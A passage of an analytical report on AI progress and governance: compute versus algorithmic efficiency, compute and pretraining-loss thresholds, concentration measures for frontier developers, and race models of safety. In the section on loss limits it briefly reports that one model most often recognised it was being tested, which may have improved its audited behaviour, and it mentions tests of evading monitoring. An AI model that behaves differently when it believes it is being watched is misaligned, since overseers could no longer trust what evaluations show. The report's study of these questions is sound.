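plus a constant, where y is the score as a fraction. The period term captures methods that the whole field shares, the company term captures a developer's private advantages ("secret sauce"), and the model term is whatever remains. A tenfold increase in compute would lift a score of 50% to 69%, or a score of 80% to 90%.

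Compute explained 32% of the variation in scores among all the models and 45% among those from ten major developers. It is therefore useful for predicting average scores but unreliable for any particular model. After accounting for company and release period, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed about 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile. By the same formula, two models from one company with identical compute could score 65% and 35%.

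The link between compute and capability has also changed over time. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capability index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks they can complete, and growth in that length sped up by 40% in October 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds acceleration in three of four measures and connects it to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. These models made a one-off jump in capability and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

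Differences between companies support that explanation. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) argues that the 2024 acceleration was really OpenAI's, and that Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025. If each company sped up when it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning, the growth rate of training compute would not have helped predict when that would happen. Someone forecasting from a steady 4.6-fold rise in compute would have missed both changes. Forecasts of political instability lost accuracy in a similar way.

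### Compute against algorithms

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to training compute. They compare Llama 2 70B, the best model in their data for the year to September 2023, with GPT-4.5, the best in early 2025, and estimate that training compute rose nearly 5,000-fold from one to the other. In their formula, this increase adds 0.79 × 3.7, or 2.9, to the log-odds of a correct answer, where 3.7 is the base-10 logarithm of the increase. Over about the same time, shared algorithmic progress had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute, which adds only 0.7.

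But the 5,000-fold rise is much larger than the growth in frontier training compute. Llama 2 was already behind the frontier when Meta released it in July 2023, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4, a considerably stronger model. At 4.6-fold a year, compute for the largest training runs would have grown about elevenfold in the 19 months from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5. The rise also implies a doubtful figure for GPT-4.5. Meta trained Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion tokens, which comes to 8.4×10²³ FLOP, so GPT-4.5 would have used about 4×10²⁷ FLOP, eight times the estimate for Grok 4, a later model.

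In the same formula, elevenfold growth would add about 0.8 to the log-odds, only slightly more than shared algorithmic progress adds. This calculation is rough, because better compute figures would also change the 0.79. But it suggests that the study's main result depends heavily on the choice of starting model and on a guess about GPT-4.5.

Kaplan, by contrast, thinks algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capability in recent years. According to 机器之心, he thinks a developer might even be able to stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. Kaplan has seen the actual compute figures for Claude, which Mertens and colleagues had not. But Anthropic has published only an upper limit that most of its models fall below, so outsiders can't check how much of the models' improvement came from compute.

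The study and Kaplan's disclosure disagree partly because they cover different periods, and each could be accurate for its own. The study's data end in March 2025, when reasoning models were new, while the disclosure concerns models released in 2026.

They also count different things. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A better algorithm may therefore come out of thousands of test runs that never appear in the final model's training compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

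labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Quadrupling research compute with the same labour would make progress almost 1.9 times as fast. If that is roughly right, a company can lead because it has more compute, even if its largest training run hardly grows. The labs' total compute would then be a better indicator than the compute used to train their best-known models.

### How fast algorithms improve

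Algorithmic efficiency is usually stated as the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given result, with estimates ranging from about threefold to more than sixteenfold. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study of models released since 2012, is at the low end. It found that the compute requirement halved about every eight months, or fell 2.8-fold a year. Its interval for the halving time was 2 to 22 months, equivalent to a yearly fall of 64-fold to 1.5-fold. The study still concluded that growth in compute had contributed more than algorithms.

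Much of the range comes from what researchers compare, and the data of Mertens and colleagues can produce nearly all of it:

| Comparison | Total gain | Approximate gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Shared progress, early 2023 to late 2024 | 7.5-fold | 3.5-fold |
| Smallest run by a major developer to reach a 15% score | 50-fold | 6-fold |
| Smallest run by any developer to reach a 15% score | 8,000-fold | 60-fold |

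The yearly rates in the last two rows assume that the gains took the full 26 months from January 2023 to March 2025. The first row describes the typical model, while the others describe the most efficient model built, which may be unusually good at the test but not at other tasks. Small models can also learn from the outputs of larger ones, and the larger models' training compute is not counted in the small models' totals. The gain from shared progress also varies by subject, and was 11-fold instead of 7.5-fold on a set of hard mathematics problems.

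How much compute a new design saves also depends on the size of the training run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, in which a design saves a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and a factor of 4 at 10²⁵ FLOP. A researcher who tests it on small models would correctly report a much smaller gain than a company that uses it at the frontier.

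The estimate of efficiency largely settles whether compute or algorithms come out ahead. If training compute grows by a factor g each year and efficiency by a factor e, effective compute grows by g × e, and the share of that growth due to algorithms, on a logarithmic scale, is

ln(e) / (ln(g) + ln(e))

| Growth in training compute per year | Gain in efficiency per year | Share due to algorithms |
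|---|---|---|
| 4.6-fold | 3-fold | 42% |
| 4.6-fold | 6-fold | 54% |
| 4.6-fold | 16-fold | 64% |
| 2-fold | 3-fold | 61% |

If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, compute contributes more to progress than algorithms do when training compute grows 4.6-fold a year, but less when it grows twofold. Current estimates are therefore consistent with either being the larger contributor. The claim that compute explains nearly everything at the frontier looks weaker, because algorithms account for about two fifths of progress even at the lowest efficiency estimate in the table.

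Developers could settle most of this by publishing each model's compute, with pretraining and reinforcement learning listed separately, and the compute of any larger model it learned from. Anthropic's own version of the capability index rose from 140.5 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 177.4 for Opus 5.5. If Opus 5.5 took about the same compute as the earlier model, that would strongly support Kaplan. If it took 30 times as much, compute could explain a large part of the rise. An experiment would be better evidence: a developer could train one model at today's scale with 2023 methods and another at 2023 scale with today's methods, then compare the two.

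### Compute thresholds as a test

A compute threshold applies the indicator directly by treating every model above a certain amount of training compute as potentially dangerous. This works only if the threshold separates the strongest models from the rest and the number of models above it stays manageable.

Forecasters expect the number of models trained with very large amounts of compute to grow quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, forecasts that developers will have trained between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. For models above 10²⁶ FLOP, the range is 45 to 148, with a median of 81. Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. Interpolating smoothly between those two figures gives about 120 at the end of 2028, which is within Kumar and Manning's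 range.

Epoch AI's forecasts of how many models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute vary widely by scenario. Its cautious scenario, in which investment levels off, has 10 such models by 2027 and 61 by 2030, while its aggressive scenario has 80 and 528. The totals also depend on what counts as a model. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one because DeepSeek built R1 by further training V3. A law that counted every released variant would cover more models.

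The count rises because a fixed threshold slides down the distribution as the largest run grows. This table starts from a largest run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP and applies growth of 4.6-fold a year:

| Years from start | Largest run, FLOP | 10²⁶ as a share of the largest run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0×10²⁶ | 20% |
| 1 | 2.3×10²⁷ | 4.3% |
| 2 | 1.1×10²⁸ | 0.9% |
| 3 | 4.9×10²⁸ | 0.2% |

A fixed compute threshold that initially covers only models with at least a fifth of the largest run's compute covers models with a five-hundredth of it three years later. Epoch AI finds that the spread of training compute relative to the largest run has been fairly consistent since 2010, with a few models near the top and many far below. A threshold set at 10% of the largest run therefore stays at roughly the same position in the distribution, and the number of models above it grows only if more developers reach the frontier.

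Kumar and Manning's median forecast for such a threshold is 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028. Epoch AI's historical median is 3 a year, rising to 11 by 2030 if a weak trend continues. The two estimates differ in level, but both change slowly, which makes the relative count a better structural indicator than the absolute one.

A relative threshold keeps the number of covered models steady, which suits a regulator with a fixed number of inspectors. But a model that was dangerous at 10²⁶ FLOP is still dangerous after the largest run has grown tenfold, and a relative threshold would no longer cover it. A falling threshold suits a regulator worried about a fixed level of danger, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. To keep covering the abilities that took 10²⁶ FLOP at the start, the threshold would have to fall to 3.7×10²⁴ after three years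 if efficiency improved threefold a year, and to 2.4×10²² if it improved sixteenfold a year.

There is little good evidence yet on whether the forecasts are on track. A count of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP would have to rely on outside estimates, and Nesov's first guess would have wrongly included the Opus 4 models. If developers can compete at the frontier with smaller training runs, the forecasts for 10²⁶ will probably be too high.

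Anthropic's disclosure is stronger evidence against using the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold as a measure of capability. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was below the threshold in early 2025, and so were most of the much stronger Claude models of 2026. California and New York both use 10²⁶ in their laws on frontier models. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the threshold to 10²⁵, which would cover more of these models but still would not distinguish them by capability.

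backslashN worries that international agreements to limit AI would fail for the same reason, because they rely on monitoring the few computing clusters big enough for frontier training. Nesov's answer is that it depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. If Fable 5 took 3×10²⁶ FLOP and the newest methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10²⁶, and matching Fable 5.2 would take more. Monitoring would then still catch an attempt to copy the strongest models, but each further gain in efficiency would make that harder.

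### Pretraining loss as an alternative

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a different yardstick. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that companies should compare their models by pretraining loss and use it to set shared safety standards. Suppose a text has T tokens, and the model gives probability pᵢ to the token that actually comes at position i, after seeing everything before it. The loss is

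L = −(1/T) × Σ ln(pᵢ)

and perplexity is e^L. A model that always predicted the right token with certainty would have a loss of zero. OpenAI's figures are 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model from November. If they use natural logarithms, the two models gave the correct token an average probability (a geometric mean) of about 47% and 48%.

Loss has an advantage over training compute because it reflects better algorithms as well as bigger runs. According to 机器之心, Pachocki also likes it because it sums up broad ability in one number, does not hit a ceiling as ordinary tests do, and is available before reinforcement learning begins. He expects new transformative abilities to appear at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes his proposal that developers agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements".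 They would not cross a limit until they had reached an agreed milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

However, loss does not change at a steady rate. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for METR and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that. To get from its November model to a loss of 0.70, OpenAI would need about 17 months at the old rate and two and a half months at the new one.

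The size of this change is uncertain. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports METR's range as four to ten times faster, and notes that measures of capability did not speed up nearly as much. OpenAI measured only 13 models, on text from its own code. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens, though he doubts the overall pattern is an artefact.

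Loss per token is hard to compare across companies because their models split text into tokens differently. Suppose one model divides a 1,000-character passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.80, and another divides it into 320 tokens with an average loss of 0.65. The second has a lower loss per token but a higher total loss, 208 against 200, so it predicted the passage slightly worse. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would solve this problem, provided the companies also agreed on a common text that none of them had trained on.

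Kaplan accepts that loss is an excellent research tool but gives three reasons not to rely on it alone as a limit. The best supported is that loss misses everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, and 机器之心 report the figures for four OpenAI models, scored on Anthropic's version of the capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
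|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss but differ by 22 points in capability. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was clearly stronger. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have equal losses, but their scores rise from 130 to 140.5. A low loss is good evidence that a model is capable, but a high loss doesn't reliably rule that out.

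Kaplan's next objection is that companies could make their models' loss look worse with almost no downside. For example, changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining can raise the loss without making the finished model any weaker. Customers never see the loss, so the company would face no penalty for doing this. To look weaker on tests of the finished model, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about it.

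The last objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. In Anthropic's automated audits of four recent models, the score for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. This evidence is weak because it covers only four models, and Kaplan acknowledges that Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which could have improved its behaviour. Stronger pretraining also makes models harder to monitor, since they can do more without writing out their reasoning.

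These objections count heavily against a limit based on loss alone, but such a limit goes further than Pachocki's proposal. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add tests of the finished model's capability and its ability to evade monitoring, along with a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants independent evaluators inside the companies, with access to unreleased models. Without them, outsiders would depend on each developer to report its own loss, just as they now depend on developers for training compute figures.

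## Counting the frontier developers

A regulator would need a list of frontier developers before it could place independent evaluators inside all of them. Published lists range from five names to more than 150. Epoch AI tracks the compute of five labs, while Cen and colleagues started their map of the industry with 36 major model providers. By the end of 2024, more than 150 organisations had released a foundation model (a large general-purpose model that others can adapt), according to *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez, 2025). At most two new producers appeared in any year before 2021, but 95 appeared in 2023.

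### Where to draw the line

Even a single ranking on a single day gives several answers. Arena, formerly LM Arena, is a website where people see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. If one model's rating is d points above another's, it should win this share of their contests:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 25 points means winning about 54% of the time, and a lead of 100 points about 64%.

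The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), gives the ratings for March 2026. Anthropic's best model led with 1,503, followed by xAI's (1,495), Google's (1,494) and OpenAI's (1,481). The best Chinese models were ByteDance's (1,464), Z.ai's (1,454), Alibaba's (1,449) and DeepSeek's (1,424). The best model from the French company Mistral scored 1,416, and Meta's scored 1,335.

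Four developers count as frontier developers if the cut-off is 25 points from the leader. A cut-off of 50 points gives at least six, and a cut-off of 100 gives at least nine. Meta falls outside all three cut-offs, although Epoch AI includes Meta's lab among the five because of the compute it uses.

### Four effective numbers

The effective number needs no size cut-off, because small developers barely affect it. But it depends on what the shares measure. Akimitsu calculated three of the indexes below, and the compute figure comes from Epoch AI's median estimates.

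| What the shares measure | Period | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models released, by company | 2025 | About 490 | 20 |
| Use on the OpenRouter platform, by company | July 2026 | 1,149 | 8.7 |
| Compute used by five large labs | December 2025 | 2,219 | 4.5 |
| Frontier models released, by country | January to July 2026 | 5,539 | 1.8 |

The count by releases is the highest because every model has the same weight, whether it is a company's flagship or a minor variant. It leaves out how good the models are and how many people use them, and it depends on the sample. Akimitsu used 164 models from Epoch AI's database for 2025, while Stanford HAI took 95 "notable" ones from the same source. OpenAI made 19 of those, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. Adding the squared shares of all the organisations Stanford HAI lists gives an HHI of about 890, equivalent to about 11 developers with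 equal shares, so the stricter selection nearly halves the effective number of developers.

OpenRouter passes requests from software developers to many companies' models, and no company had as much as a fifth of its traffic. However, *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) points out that the data leave out large enterprises with negotiated contracts and the AI companies' own consumer products, such as the ChatGPT app. OpenRouter's customers are also unusually ready to switch models. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) decided against using OpenRouter's figures in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, partly because the figures favour models that customers can't easily get elsewhere. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) puts the HHI for paid model services at 2,086 in early 2026, equivalent to 4.8 equal-sized companies instead of 8.7.

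The compute calculation starts by adding up the five medians and dividing each by the total:

| Developer | H100-equivalents used | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28.4% | 0.0809 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 25.8% | 0.0668 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19.4% | 0.0377 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 16.3% | 0.0264 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 10.0% | 0.0101 |
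| Total | 6,127,000 | 100% | 0.2219 |

HHI = 10,000 × 0.2219 = 2,219

effective number = 10,000 / 2,219 ≈ 4.5

Errors in the estimates make little difference. Google DeepMind's estimate has the widest range, but setting it to either end, with the other labs at their medians, keeps the effective number between 4.1 and 4.5. The number of labs included matters more. With five labs, the effective number cannot exceed five, so 4.5 means that these labs are fairly equal in size, not that the world has only four or five serious developers. Adding five hypothetical labs with 200,000 H100-equivalents each would raise it to 6.0. The measure leaves out every Chinese developer and doesn't separate compute used for training models from compute used for serving customers.

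The count by country treats all of a country's companies as one holder. That makes sense for asking which governments could regulate the frontier, but it leaves out competition within each country. The sample also affects which country comes first. In Akimitsu's data for 2025, Chinese organisations released 79 models and American ones 68, while Stanford HAI's notable models include 50 from the United States and 30 from China.

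### How stable the counts have been

Akimitsu finds that the company index for releases stayed near 500 while the country index rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026. The country index can rise without any change in the company index. If 20 companies each release the same number of models, the company index is 500 wherever they are. The country index is 2,500 if those companies are spread evenly over four countries and 5,000 if they are spread evenly over two, so the number of governments that matter can halve while the number of developers stays the same.

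The 2026 figure comes from only 23 models, so a few releases could change it substantially. If each model belongs to one country, the only split that gives 5,539 is 16, 6 and 1. Had two of the 16 come from the second country instead, the index would have been 4,934. Data from 2025, the last complete year, give a better estimate. China had 48% of releases that year and the United States had 41%, which gives an index between about 4,050 and 4,150, depending on how the other countries divided the rest. That is equivalent to about two and a half countries, compared with 3.4 in 2023. The country index therefore rose substantially between 2023 and 2025.

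The company index for 2026 covers 23 models, so it can't go below 435, the score if each model came from a different company. A value near 500 was therefore likely whatever happened to the industry. The earlier years are more informative, and Cebrian and colleagues' separate collection of 418 models, most of them from 2019 to 2024, is consistent with them. One producer made about 17% of those models and the top eight made about half, which implies an index of at least 460 or so.

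Measures of use have changed much faster. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* reports that the HHI for model services fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 three years later, as OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%. The paper calls the market now moderately concentrated, based on the 2,500 threshold for high concentration that American authorities used until 2023. Under the current threshold of 1,800, the market is still highly concentrated.

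Longpre and colleagues analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, which anyone can download. The concentration of downloads fell steeply after 2022 as thousands of hobbyists and small groups adapted image generators, then rose again in 2025 as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models became popular. They suggest this may be a cycle, in which a new technology disperses power before its leaders regain it. The data cover only about one such cycle, so the idea remains speculative.

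Data on training runs also show large swings in how many developers could have trained at the frontier. If the largest run of a year takes half of all the compute used to train released models, at most two developers can have trained at that scale. If it takes 5%, up to 20 could have. Kumar and Manning find that GPT-3 took 46% of the total in 2020, Google's Minerva 15% in 2022 and Google's Gemini Ultra 37% in 2023. At most two, six and two developers, respectively, could have trained at that scale in those years.

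### The same number, different companies

An index can stay the same while the companies it covers change. The table shows who led at four dates. The 2018 entry is based on which labs produced the most influential models, and the others are based on Arena ratings.

| Date | Leaders |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Google Brain, DeepMind and OpenAI |
| Early 2023 | OpenAI, with Google 205 points behind |
| February 2025 | OpenAI and DeepSeek, five points apart |
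| March 2026 | Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI, within 22 points |

Three of the organisations in the last two rows did not exist in 2018. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral, Moonshot and 01.AI all formed between 2021 and 2023. Mergers also changed the list. Google combined Google Brain with DeepMind in 2023, which reduced the number of labs but not the number of competing companies, and xAI is now part of SpaceX.

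Some companies fell behind without shutting down. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40–60% of open-model downloads, according to Longpre and colleagues. By March 2026, Meta's best model was 168 points behind the leader on Arena. Lists of frontier developers can also go out of date quickly. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning named Inflection as a newcomer training models at the frontier, but Microsoft had hired most of its staff the year before.

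Tracking a list of fixed length, such as the top five developers, separates turnover from changes in the number of leaders. In Stanford HAI's totals, the five developers with the most notable models from 2014 to 2024 were Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia. In 2025 the top five were OpenAI, Google, Alibaba, Anthropic and xAI. These counts are a rough guide to leadership, since they include research models far from the frontier. For anyone relying on safety agreements, turnover matters more than the number of leaders, because an agreement signed only by the earlier five would have covered just two of the top five in 2025.

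### Convergence in the public rankings

The leading public models have become much closer in quality. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) followed 422 models from 59 organisations on Arena. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model fell by 53%, and the gap between the leader and the fiftieth fell by 66%. One company can have several models in the top ten, so they also counted developers. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold, and the number within 200 points rose 1.4-fold.

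Under the ratings formula, OpenAI's best model would have beaten Google's in about 77% of contests in early 2023. In March 2026, the top-ranked company's model would have beaten the fourth-ranked company's in only 53%.

Raman and colleagues also looked at how developers catch up. Arena rates models separately in categories such as coding, mathematics and creative writing. They compared how much each new flagship model improved in a category with how far its predecessor had trailed the best rival there. Each extra 10 points of deficit was associated with 4.8 points of extra improvement. Correcting for noise in the ratings hardly changed this result. Noise could have accounted for part of it, because a model rated too low by chance will tend to have a successor that seems much better.

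Some developers still kept the same relative strengths and weaknesses throughout, such as Cohere's strength in creative writing, so they did not become interchangeable. Use on OpenRouter also spread out. Its effective number of developers rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026, which is too fast for a slow indicator. If Akimitsu's figure of 8.7 for July 2026 is comparable, the platform had the equivalent of only about three developers at the start of 2025.

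Arena ratings could exaggerate the convergence. Stanford HAI cites research by Singh and colleagues (2025) arguing that companies can test several variants of a model privately and publish the best. Companies can also train on data from Arena-style contests, which raises their Arena scores without necessarily improving their models elsewhere. Voters may also be unable to tell strong models apart on everyday questions. If two models both write a good birthday poem, the votes will split evenly even if only one can do a week of programming work. The ratings are therefore good evidence that many companies can satisfy ordinary users, but weaker evidence that they are equally close on the hardest tasks.

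### Whether business ties are becoming more concentrated

Cen and colleagues reach an apparently opposite conclusion, that concentration in the AI industry is rising. They map business ties such as investments, partnerships and supply deals, and measure each company's share of those ties. Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have the most ties.

They used three measures. The Gini coefficient runs from 0, when every company has the same number of ties, towards 1, when a single company has them all. The second is the share of ties held by the best-connected tenth of companies. The third is the effective number, which is 1/HHI with the HHI on a scale from 0 to 1. For the whole period from November 2022 to October 2026, the Gini coefficient was 0.835, the top tenth held 80% of the ties, and the effective number was 51.

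Cen and colleagues report that all three measures trended upwards between December 2022 and June 2026 and take this as evidence of growing concentration. But by their own definition, a rising 1/HHI means less concentration, so two of the measures support their conclusion and one contradicts it.

A wave of small entrants could produce exactly this pattern. Suppose an industry has ten companies with ten ties each, and 90 newcomers arrive with one tie each:

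| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0 | 0.43 |
| Share of ties held by the top tenth | 10% | 53% |
| Effective number (1/HHI) | 10 | 33 |

The original companies have gained nothing, and each one's share of the ties has fallen from 10% to about 5%. The Gini coefficient rises because the newcomers are so much smaller, and the top tenth's share rises because that tenth is now ten companies instead of one. Cen and colleagues infer that activity is growing faster among the largest companies than at the fringe, but these trends alone are not enough evidence for that. The combined share of a fixed number of companies, such as the ten best connected, would be a better test.

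The ties are also a poor measure of market power. An investment of several billion dollars counts the same as a minor partnership, and Cen and colleagues acknowledge that weighting companies by revenue would probably show higher concentration. Their searches started from model providers and used English-language documents, so growing press coverage of a few famous companies could look like growing dominance.

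Public models can be converging even if ties are concentrating. A company that wants to match the leaders needs chips and data centres, and it usually gets them from the same few suppliers. Each successful newcomer narrows the gaps on Arena while adding ties to companies such as Nvidia and Google. The data fit this explanation reasonably well, because ties involving compute and hardware had an effective number of 18, compared with 28 for ties involving models. Competition among developers may therefore give customers more choice without making the developers less dependent on their suppliers.

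### Models that stay inside the companies

Public rankings cover only released models. OpenAI's unreleased model from November 2026 had a lower pretraining loss than GPT-6.2 Astra, so a company's best released model is not always its best model. If the leading companies hold back their strongest models longer than their rivals do, the rankings understate their lead.

The size of the error depends on how fast models improve and how much the delays differ:

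hidden lead = rate of improvement × (leader's delay − rival's delay)

The top Arena rating rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. At that pace, a leader that kept its best model internal for six months while its rivals released theirs immediately would have a hidden lead of about 45 points. That is twice the gap between the first and fourth companies in March 2026. If every company waited six months, the rankings would be out of date but the gaps between companies would be about right.

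The calculation assumes that companies improve at the same rate. A company whose internal models speed up its own research could pull further ahead, and the public rankings would not show this until it released those models. The gap between the best internal models could therefore be growing even as the public rankings appear to converge. To rule that out, outsiders would need to know when each company finished training its strongest model and how well the model performed then.

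Holding models back affects the four effective numbers differently. Counts of releases and measures of use on OpenRouter miss internal models completely. Epoch AI's estimates of compute include the chips that train and run internal models, so a company that stopped releasing models would still appear in the data. This is the main advantage of counting developers by compute, even though the list of companies is short and the estimates have wide ranges. But compute shows only that a company has the means to build a strong model, not how strong its best model is.

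## Whether more competitors means less safety

People count frontier developers mainly because they expect competition to make each developer less careful. A company that spends three months testing a model gives its rivals three months to catch up, and the more rivals it has, the more likely one of them is to do so. Most mathematical models of the AI race support this expectation, but the evidence from banks, airlines and AI companies is mixed.

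### A race in which safety costs speed

Many later papers build on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The probability that this AI works equals the winning team's s. If it doesn't work, it causes a disaster that hurts everyone.

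A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team therefore has no reason to compete as long as

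s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or s ≤ Δ/e

The leader chooses the highest safety that keeps its rival out, which is Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is larger than that.

For example, suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, with enmity of 0.5. The lead is 0.3, so the leader chooses a safety of 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40%. A third team with a capability of 0.8 would cut the lead to 0.1 and raise the chance of disaster to 80%. A third team at 0.5 would not change the chance of disaster, because the lead would still be 0.3. A third team at 1.5 would reduce it to zero, because that team would be far enough ahead to choose full safety.

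The risk in this version of the model depends on the gap between the top two teams. Adding teams raises the risk on average because the expected gap, μ/(n + 1) for n teams, shrinks. If μ and e are both 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams, 75% with three and 83% with five. An observer who could measure the gap would learn more from it than from the number of teams.

### When more teams make the race safer

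Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that don't know even that. In the second case, all teams choose the same level of safety, s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth se, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, for an expected loss of ε/n. Setting the gain and the loss equal gives s = μ/(en), again with a maximum of 1.

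The table applies their formulas with enmity set to 0.5. When μ is 1, a team can make up for any difference in skill by giving up safety, but skill matters much more than risk-taking when μ is 6.

| Weight of skill | What teams know | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1 | Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| μ = 1 | Their own capability | 56% | 72% |
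| μ = 1 | Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |
| μ = 6 | Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| μ = 6 | Their own capability | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| μ = 6 | Everyone's capability | 8.1% | 18.7% |

Adding teams lowers the risk in only one row. When each team knows just its own capability, only the weak ones take risks, and adding teams makes a strong winner more likely. But at this level of enmity, five teams are safer than two only if μ is above about 3.8, where the chance of disaster is already close to 5% or lower.

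Enmity can matter as much as the number of teams. If everyone's capability is known and μ is 1, doubling enmity from 0.5 to 1 raises the two-team risk from 42% to 67%, as much as going from two teams to five would. Sharing the prize would reduce enmity, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) proposes that developers promise in advance to share extreme profits.

The model also leaves out luck, since the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, made the outcome of a two-state race partly random. If one state's score is d higher than the other's, it wins with probability

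1 / (1 + e^(−md))

where e is now the base of natural logarithms and m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 62% chance of winning if m is 5 and a 99% chance if m is 50.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities makes the race safer than private knowledge when small leads are not decisive, because states that learn they are far apart compete less. When small leads are decisive, public knowledge is more dangerous, because states that learn they are close drop their precautions. Public rankings of AI models could therefore make developers more or less careful, depending on how much advantage a narrow lead gives.

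### Newer models of the AI race

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, looks at how fast labs choose to go. Each lab divides its compute between customers and capability research, with a fixed 5% for safety research. Going slower gives safety research more time before each new level of capability, but it also worsens the lab's odds of winning the market. A lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the total hazard by at least

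Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. N multiplies r because each lab counts only one Nth of the danger it creates. With three labs, r = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 0.5, the required reduction is 8.25% a month.

| Racing labs | Required reduction in hazard per month of delay | Compute spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
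|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 81% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 95% | 81% |

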